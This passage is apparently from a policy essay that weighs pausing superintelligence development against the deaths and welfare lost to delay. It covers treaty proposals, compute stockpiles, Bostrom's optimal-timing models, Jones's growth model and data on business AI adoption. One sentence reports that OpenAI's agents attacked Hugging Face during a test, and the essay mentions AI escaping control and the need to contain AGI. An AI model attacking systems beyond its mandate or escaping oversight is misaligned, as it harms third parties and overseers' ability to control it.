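Supporters of a ban say people can have most of the promised abundance without superintelligence. The institute opens its 2025 statement by saying that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". The MIRI treaty would let people keep using existing models and would make exceptions for narrow AI, meaning systems for a particular application, such as self-driving cars. Hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing AI for years after frontier training stopped.

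The claim is plausible for benefits that depend on adoption or on a specialised tool, but weaker for discoveries that need general research ability. Scher and colleagues themselves list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the downsides of their treaty.

Plan A offers abundance through billions of AI researchers rather than through narrow or present-day systems. Astral Codex Ten imagines cancer cures by 2035 and double- or even triple-digit yearly economic growth, and argues that this slow world would be richer than the fast one Andreessen hopes for. But the comparison relies on the team's own very high growth forecasts. If human-level AI is less productive than they expect, Plan A will provide much less.

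Most people who hold this view deny that they oppose technology. Scher and colleagues write that bans are usually a poor response to dangerous technologies and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want an exception for superintelligence because it could kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten admits that everyone who wants to stop a technology considers their own case exceptional. The exception therefore has to rest on evidence about this technology rather than on a general warning about progress.

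### Whether a pause could become permanent

A temporary ban can last longer than the reasons for it. Scientists might never reach a consensus, the public might never approve, and officials whose jobs depend on the ban might resist lifting it. While the ban lasted, people would go without whatever superintelligence could have given them.

The usual reply is that a later government can repeal a law, whereas nobody can undo extinction. This is true, but a later government might not repeal the law. Clear conditions for ending a ban would help more. The MIRI treaty includes possible conditions but leaves their details open, and those in the 2025 statement could be very hard to satisfy. A fixed review date, when officials had to publish their reasons for continuing, would make it harder for a ban to survive through inertia.

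The AI Futures Project worries more about a pause that ends too soon. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that even a well-run complete stop could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. The project therefore wants the world to resume development under good conditions while an agreement still holds. Some critics want a pause of more than 25 years, partly so that people could use biological or other means to increase human intelligence before attempting alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that such enhancement could reach most people even within 60 years.

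### The stockpile of computing power

If companies keep building data centres while AI research stands still, a collapse of the pause could be more dangerous than no pause. Tom Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a burst of recursive self-improvement, about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of K, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

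5^(log₁₀ K).

A 100-fold increase gives a factor of 5², or 25, and a 10,000-fold increase gives 5⁴, or 625. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the agreement had stopped them from using, and a country that broke the agreement could apply them all at once.

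How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without the plan. If an uncontrolled explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. If a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile creates a danger that might not have existed otherwise.

The AI Futures Project proposes deterring cheating through mutually assured compute destruction. The US would put data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put data centres in Canada, within America's. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres. Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice a violation within hours, or that a government would then act. A country that retaliated would lose its own data centres too, along with much of its economy if robots and chip factories also had to be destroyed, and retaliating would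 not help it win the race. A president might therefore hesitate, and a delay of a few days could make the response too late.

Davidson leans towards stopping the growth of computing power first and allowing slow improvements in software, because governments could add data centres later but would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth. However, efficient software can leak to secret projects and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. The difficulty of destroying data centres is a good reason to limit construction during a long pause, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause of a few months.

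The MIRI treaty is less exposed because it also restricts research, but it would leave existing chips in place and allow new ones under monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could therefore quickly break out of the treaty. They say rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) had already proposed limiting the stockpile of chips directly, through a draft moratorium on new AI data centres.

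### Who would enforce a ban

A lasting ban needs powerful enforcers. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would control the agreement. Governments would monitor chips, interview researchers and use intelligence agencies to look for secret work. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against critics or rival companies.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing the race would concentrate power even more, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If it is far away, people would live under the surveillance for years to prevent a concentration of power that might not have happened.

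The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could abuse risk assessments more easily than fixed shares of computing power, because an assessor's judgement can hide favouritism. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see all computing but has no procedure for deciding what they should allow. Without one, the two governments could bargain in private over which research to ban. Davidson also fears that Plan A would help China catch up, and that if the agreement then failed, China might win the race and leave the world under a single dictator.

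### Precaution against delay

A rule that forbids any action until someone proves it safe would also forbid a ban, because nobody can prove that a ban would not drive development into secret military projects or start a war over enforcement. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen while the world waited for AI that might have helped prevent it.

Astral Codex Ten accepts this. It argues that alignment work makes AI less dangerous during a delay while other dangers accumulate, so further waiting eventually does more harm than good. It expects this to happen after decades rather than centuries.

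How long a delay can be justified depends heavily on the background risk. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and that a delay would halve it. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, waiting would add five percentage points of other risk after about 51 years, so a halt of several decades could be justified. At 1% a year, waiting would add that much risk after about five years, which would rule out most of the long delays that MIRI has in mind.

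Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that the burden of proof should fall on the builder, but only by deriving that from these probabilities. They have to show that building now is more dangerous than waiting, and show it again each time they want to extend the ban.

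## What a year of delay costs in lives and welfare

The calculations so far compare the danger from AI with other dangers to humanity as a whole. They leave out people whom advanced AI might have saved from dying of ordinary causes during a delay. The claim that delay is itself a harm rests on these deaths. Their number depends on what AI could cure and how soon, and how much they matter relative to extinction depends on whether only people alive today count.

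### A count of lives

About 170,000 people die every day. That is roughly 62 million a year, or 0.75% of humanity. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that superintelligence would end all death the moment it arrived. Let p be the catastrophe probability if developers launch it now, and p′ the probability if they launch it a year later. A year's delay then leaves more people alive if

p − p′ > 0.0075 × (1 − p′).

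When the probability of catastrophe is small, the delay has to lower it by about 0.75 percentage points. When it is around 50%, a reduction of about 0.37 points is enough, because half of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

The required improvement shrinks if AI achieves less. The last row of the table counts years of life instead of lives, based on the assumption that the average person has 40 years left and would lose them all in a catastrophe.

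| What AI would achieve | Loss from a year's delay | Fall in catastrophe probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths at once | 62 million lives | 0.75 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | 31 million lives | 0.37 points |
| Prevent a tenth of all deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.07 points |
| Postpone every death by ten years | 620 million years of life | 0.19 points |

Delaying AI by a year can eventually lead to as many deaths when cures spread slowly as when they spread quickly. If a cure takes ten years to spread after AI discovers it, a year's delay moves the whole schedule back by a year. But if hospitals or regulators would not be ready before a fixed date, a year's delay would cause no additional deaths, provided AI still arrived in time.

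Two years of delay, the upper end of Amodei's "extra year or two," would mean lost cures equivalent to up to 1.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, plus about 0.2 points of background risk. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1.7 points. That is less than a tenth of the danger for someone who puts the probability at 20%, but someone who puts it at 1% could not justify a delay of that length. Andreessen is right that a delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths if the cures are good enough, but a modest gain in safety would outweigh even that loss.

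### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) contains the most detailed calculation of this kind. It takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live in the future.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics of AI do. Someone with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but the risk of a fatal heart attack adds up the longer they go without the operation. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Similarly, everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

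He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

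(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

The choice between now and never is also one that few people face or defend. Bostrom himself notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The 97% figure therefore counts against a permanent ban but has little bearing on a delay of a few years.

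### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows waiting. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the danger falls, in continuous terms. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch once the catastrophe probability has dropped to

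p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research achieves nothing, r is zero and p* is 97%, as before. If it removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, p* is about 19%. If it removes half, p* is 3.4%, because a short wait then brings a large gain. The table gives the best delays for several starting probabilities.

| Danger removed each year | 5% at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
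| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4-year figure comes from the formula. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years instead, apparently copied by mistake from the neighbouring column.

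Long waits make sense in this model when the danger is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. If research reduces the danger quickly, a short wait is enough, and if research doesn't reduce it at all, there is no reason to wait. The advice to launch despite a 95% chance of extinction applies only in the top row, where waiting can't make the launch safer.

The model's death rate is too high for short delays. At a constant annual risk of 1/40, about 2.5% of humanity, some 200 million people, would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom chose the rate so that people would have 40 years left on average, but the death rate among people alive today would start lower and rise as they aged.

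With the actual death rate of 0.75% and research that removes 10% of the danger each year, p* falls from 19% to 6%. If the death rate stayed at 0.75%, people facing a 20% danger should wait about eleven years instead of eight months. The right wait is somewhere in between, because the death rate would rise during the wait.

### Discounting, better lives and the worse off

Bostrom then makes three adjustments. The first discounts future years of life by 3% a year. This usually favours waiting, because it greatly reduces the value of the centuries that superintelligence might add but barely reduces the loss from an early death.

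He next assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, which makes waiting less attractive. But this effect has a limit, because even if life became 10,000 times better, people would still want to improve their chance of living to see it.

Finally, he allows for the diminishing value of extra years, meaning that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. This makes people more cautious. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The next table shows the best delay at each stage if the danger starts at 50%.

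| Assumptions | Research removes 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Reasonable people disagree about all three adjustments. Depending on the adjustments, the answer in the first column ranges from zero to 29 years, while the last column hardly changes. How quickly research makes AI safer therefore matters more than the details of how to value life, at least when that research is fast.

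The length of a delay also doesn't show how much danger remains when it ends. With all three adjustments, the extinction risk at launch in the last row is 48%, 21% and 4%.

The best date also differs from person to person. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore launch sooner. He rejects the opposing view that society should mainly protect the young because a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life. His reason is that old age would no longer bring illness and decline. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

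His reply about the value of old age is convincing. But giving priority to the worse off supports an early launch only if they would receive the treatments. If the rich got the treatments first, the poor would share the risk of extinction immediately but benefit much later.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use its help. In his scenarios, the danger then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that.

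In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the danger each year until then. If the danger starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI is ready, which uses up the period of fast progress. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the point where they could deploy AGI, then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it.

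In this scenario, going straight to AGI skips five years of earlier research and raises the extinction risk at launch from 20% to 26%. At actual death rates, about 4% of people would die during those five years. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, which are the same either way, about 77% of today's population would survive on the slower path and 74% on the faster one. At the model's higher death rate, only 70% would survive on the slower path. If only lives are counted, the advice to hurry therefore depends on that higher rate. Discounting and the promise of a better life after AGI still favour speed, but they are weaker reasons to accept six more percentage points of extinction risk.

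The advice to pause late is more robust, and it doesn't require anyone to hurry beforehand. But it assumes that almost all the danger comes at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do harm before it is fully deployed. A developer who reached AGI quickly would have to contain it during the pause and would know less about how to do that.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people decide when to launch as evidence comes in instead of fixing a date. If AGI is again five years away and people don't know how dangerous it will be, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by about two years. The tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

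He warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later pause that they needed more. A national security exemption could move research into secret military projects. Poor regulation could burden useful products without reducing the real danger. If a leading developer pauses on its own, it avoids many of these problems because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that any leader is now only a few months ahead.

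These are good reasons to design a pause carefully and schedule it late, but weaker reasons to oppose every pause, because the list includes no probabilities. Bostrom accepts that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones weighs the economic growth AI could bring against the risk of extinction. He thinks AI could matter more than electricity or the internet but could also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. A summary of his lecture by Markus' Academy (2023) describes two models in which a planner makes this choice for everyone.

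In the version that Bostrom summarises, the planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant extinction risk each year. Let g be the growth that AI adds, δ the yearly extinction risk, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by g but brings a probability δ of losing everything. If consumption would stay constant without AI, running it is worthwhile as long as

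g > δ × v.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds 10% growth a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The gain is 10% and the expected loss is 6%, so the planner runs the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so the value of a year of life rises. When it reaches ten years of consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and the planner switches the AI off.

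How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by the parameter γ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. A higher γ makes each doubling worth less than the one before. The last column shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for unlimited consumption.

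| γ | Years the AI runs | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest one-off risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 7.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 7.7% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, but at γ = 2 it accepts less than 5%. Bostrom likewise reports that the best running time in Jones's paper depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start and the planner would never run the AI, whatever the value of γ.

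Longer life can justify more risk than higher consumption because its value diminishes less as people get more of it. A person with three houses gains little from a fourth, but an extra healthy decade can be worth almost as much as the one before. At γ = 2, unlimited consumption alone justifies a one-off extinction risk of up to 14%. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining years of life, the limit would rise to 57%. In this model, people who expect AI to bring mainly material abundance have little reason to accept a substantial risk of extinction.

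The basic model assumes a constant yearly risk and a safe off switch. This describes misuse well but not a superintelligence that escapes human control, because nobody could switch it off after 4.5 years and keep the gains. The model also leaves out safety research during a pause. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include this research, but a coding error affected the original table of the best pauses. With the error corrected, a pause is best in some cases where the original table had none.

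### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Society can also spend money to lower the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a companion paper on how much to spend. As a rough estimate, a life is worth about 109 years of consumption, assuming 40 years of remaining life, 3% discounting and a value of six years of consumption for each year of life. Lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth more than a year of everyone's consumption.

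On these assumptions, and counting only people alive today, spending 5% of one year's consumption on safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the extinction risk by just 0.05 percentage points. If AI could end all death, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by about 0.75 points to be worthwhile. If spending works, it therefore requires a much smaller sacrifice than delay, but some safety research may need time that money can't replace.

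### Whether future people count

Bostrom's conclusions change most if future generations matter. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation leaves them out. He points out that Bostrom helped to found longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's choices. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing a defense. Readers may take the paper as a case for speed, but when critics attack it, Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what one perspective implies.

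In the forum discussion, Bostrom responded to a similar complaint by saying he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, so it makes sense to study it separately first.

That is a fair defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of the presentation, because the paper does not repeat this condition every time it makes the surgery comparison or advises moving quickly. The paper also calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the forum version calls this "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better, since no one has shown that the cures are possible.

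From an impersonal perspective, ordinary deaths during a delay matter much less than humanity's chance of survival. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other risks that build up while people wait. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would reduce the launch risk by no more than the other risks would grow.

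If research removes 10% of the danger each year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, people should wait until the risk from AI is below 1%. If that risk starts at 20%, the wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. With a background hazard of 1% a year, the wait is about eight years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

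Even a slight concern for later generations can justify a longer wait. In the same example, waiting five years past Bostrom's best date lowers the life expectancy of people alive today by only 3% but reduces the extinction risk from 19% to 11%. Someone willing to give up 3% of a very long life to protect everyone who might come later should choose to wait the extra five years.

One participant in the forum discussion argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. But his formula would not justify the gamble for a 1% chance of living 1,400 years, because that is worth 14 years and people would give up 40. It would justify the gamble for a 3% chance, which is worth 42 years. Another participant replied that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates. That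 may be true, but people can have few children and still very much want humanity to continue.

### Consent and other values

Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but if a company launches superintelligence, everyone takes the risk, including people who would rather live an ordinary life. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

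Bostrom replied to a related objection in the forum that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. He thinks people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is right, but it means his results can't justify a company launching without asking anyone.

Neither the people who die during a delay nor those who would die in a failed launch have consented to the risk. A vote would have to cover both delaying and launching, and the old and the sick might reasonably vote differently from the young. However, a failed launch would take away the lives people could otherwise expect, while a delay would leave those prospects as they are. Many people think it is worse to impose a new danger on someone than to leave an existing one in place.

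People may also want things besides their own survival, such as happiness for their children, a world that continues after they die, or a world they can understand. In the forum discussion, Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but added that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. He thinks the two roughly cancel out. He said that addressing the wish for the world to continue would require a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He also said that AI could help people understand the world by giving better explanations.

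The point about parents and children works only for relatives who are already alive, since a grandchild not yet born has no counterpart among the old. The model also rates a launch certain to kill half of all people as equal to one with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because, as Bostrom notes, the catastrophe probability can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. But humanity would recover from the first launch and might not survive the second. Most people would probably consider the first a monstrous crime, however long the survivors lived.

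Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, since he offers no survey, but it is believable because many people refuse a coin toss for a doubled lifespan. Researchers could survey people to find out. A useful survey would tell them the odds with and without a delay, and ask separately about their own lives and the survival of later generations.

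## Whether slowing frontier models would delay the benefits

People who estimate the harm from delay usually assume that if better models arrive a year late, cures and cheaper goods will too. This is right for benefits that need abilities AI does not yet have, but it could be badly wrong for those that today's models could already provide if more people used them well.

### Adoption or capability

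A commentary in The National argues that most companies are far from making full use of the AI they already have, so slowing frontier models would give them time to catch up. If adoption is the limit, AI use should spread gradually however quickly new models appear, early gains should be small, and a one-year slowdown should make little difference to the economy.

If model capability limits the benefits, important results should follow soon after new models, and older models should fail to produce them even with expert users. Delaying frontier models by a year would then postpone those results by up to a year.

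A discovery made later also spreads later, so delaying it can do harm even when adoption is slow. Delay does little harm only where users would still be busy with earlier tools when the new one arrived.

### How far businesses have got

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The question originally covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an economic policy group. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function, and the share was 17.3%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses the Bureau's data to show that the share had reached 24.6% by early October 2026. Health care and social assistance were slightly ahead, at 27.6%.

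The newest figure is harder to interpret because the wording changed again. President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the Bureau changed its question on 19 October. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that 24.2% of firms answered yes after the change, while the share that did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and the share at the end of July was 22%. One would expect such steady growth if adoption depends more on firms' own plans than on the latest model.

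Even a firm that says it uses AI may use it very little. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, cites a February Census survey in which about half of the businesses using AI appeared to have no specified task for it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms from its own training programme, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

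Payment records show a higher share but a similar pattern. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 56.8% of its American customers paid for AI in October. These customers use more digital tools than most firms, so the figure doesn't represent the whole economy. Half of them spent $16.32 or less per employee that month, while the typical firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of its customers provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp customers. Many of these heavy spenders are technology companies, financial firms and start-ups, and a slower frontier would affect them first. Maya Mikhailov, who heads Savvi AI, says most business customers don't use the newest models anyway (PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*).

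### Why more use has not meant much more output

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. In organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Four-fifths of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025.

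The proportion of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6%, so the flat share does not appear to conceal growing gains at the firms that already benefit. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries early in the year, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Both surveys rely on people's impressions and predate the autumn's models.

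Software is a better test because researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

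Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not rise. The study leaves out software companies write for internal use, where the gains may be different.

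Demirer and his co-authors explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. A simple formula with this elasticity is

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, X is code and H is human review. The equal weights are only an illustration. Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

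A more capable model could relieve the bottleneck by reviewing code as well as writing it. The study offers some support for this, since autocomplete raised releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%. So the results don't show that capability no longer matters, even for software.

### What happened with electricity

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American power stations began operating in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

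A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. They gained much more once every machine had its own motor, because they could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. The new layout often required a new building, and few owners wanted to demolish a factory that still made money. Workers and engineers also had to learn the new methods.

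Improving generators faster would not have rebuilt those factories. But electricity also became cheaper over the same decades, so reorganisation was not the only cause. AI may spread faster than electricity did, since a firm can subscribe in an afternoon. The share of UK businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32% between the government's 2025 and 2026 surveys, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026).

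The same article reports two scenarios that the British Chambers of Commerce based on research by Anthropic. In one, AI raises productivity by 35% on 4% of work tasks, and GDP is about 2% higher by the end of 2031 than it would otherwise be. In the other, AI raises productivity by 57% on 12% of tasks, and GDP is over 10% higher. Most of the difference comes from the share of tasks, which is three times as large in the second scenario. But that share depends partly on what models can do, so the scenarios don't completely separate adoption from capability.

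### What older models could not do

The best evidence that model capability is what limits the benefits comes from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the problems between those dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but faulty problems could explain only part of such a large gap.

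On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. They include a result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) notes that many of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check makes logical errors unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

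These discoveries did not require thousands of firms to reorganise. One capable model can produce a proof that everyone can use, so Census figures on the average business are weak evidence of how much frontier models matter for research. But a theorem may take decades to improve anyone's life, if it ever does.

The evidence from biology is weaker. Reuters reported that Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true if Claude did useful analysis on the group's discovery. Outsiders would need dated notes and a full record of the group's exchanges with Claude to determine what each contributed. Until they can examine these, the case is poor evidence that a newer model made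 a discovery that was previously out of reach.

### Cheaper AI without a more capable frontier

If frontier models stopped improving, their existing abilities could still get cheaper to use. Chip makers would keep building more efficient chips, and engineers would find ways to run the same model with less computation. Engineers could also train smaller models to imitate larger ones. Competition could push sellers to pass on the savings.

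Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price its customers paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. This average doesn't track the price of a fixed level of ability, because some customers may have switched to weaker models. Altman's claim that the price falls tenfold each year is about a fixed level of ability. Even if that price fell by only two-thirds a year, a task that costs $90 today would cost $10 in two years.

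Lower prices would help many of the firms that are behind. About a fifth of the respondents in McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their use of AI, and the best public models are already too expensive for many tasks. AI could therefore still do much more useful work even if frontier models improved more slowly. But a ban on all training would prevent companies from making new small models, so prices would probably fall more slowly.

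### A drug from idea to patient

The claim that delay causes deaths depends most on medicine. The table shows the stages of drug development, using round figures because the process varies greatly.

| Stage | Time | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it | 3 years | Most of the work |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | Planning and analysis |
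| Phase 1 trial, mainly of safety | 1 year | Little |
| Phase 2 trial, an early test of benefit | 2 years | Choice of dose and patients |
| Phase 3 trial, a large comparison | 3 years | Recruitment and paperwork |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | Preparation of documents |

Trials and review take seven of the eleven years. If AI completed the first stage instantly, the drug would still take eight years. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, and had a candidate in about 18 months. It took more than four further years to publish results from a trial with 71 patients, and larger trials still had to follow.

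Amodei discusses such limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more people would achieve with more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a brilliant AI may have to wait for cells to grow, for data, or for people to change a law.

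He nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. One of his reasons is that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and small benefits take many patients to detect. A drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many. Better drugs would also fail less often. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, so if AI halved the failures, the same number of candidates would yield several times as many treatments. But doctors would still need years to find out whether a drug prevents a slowly developing disease or causes harm later.

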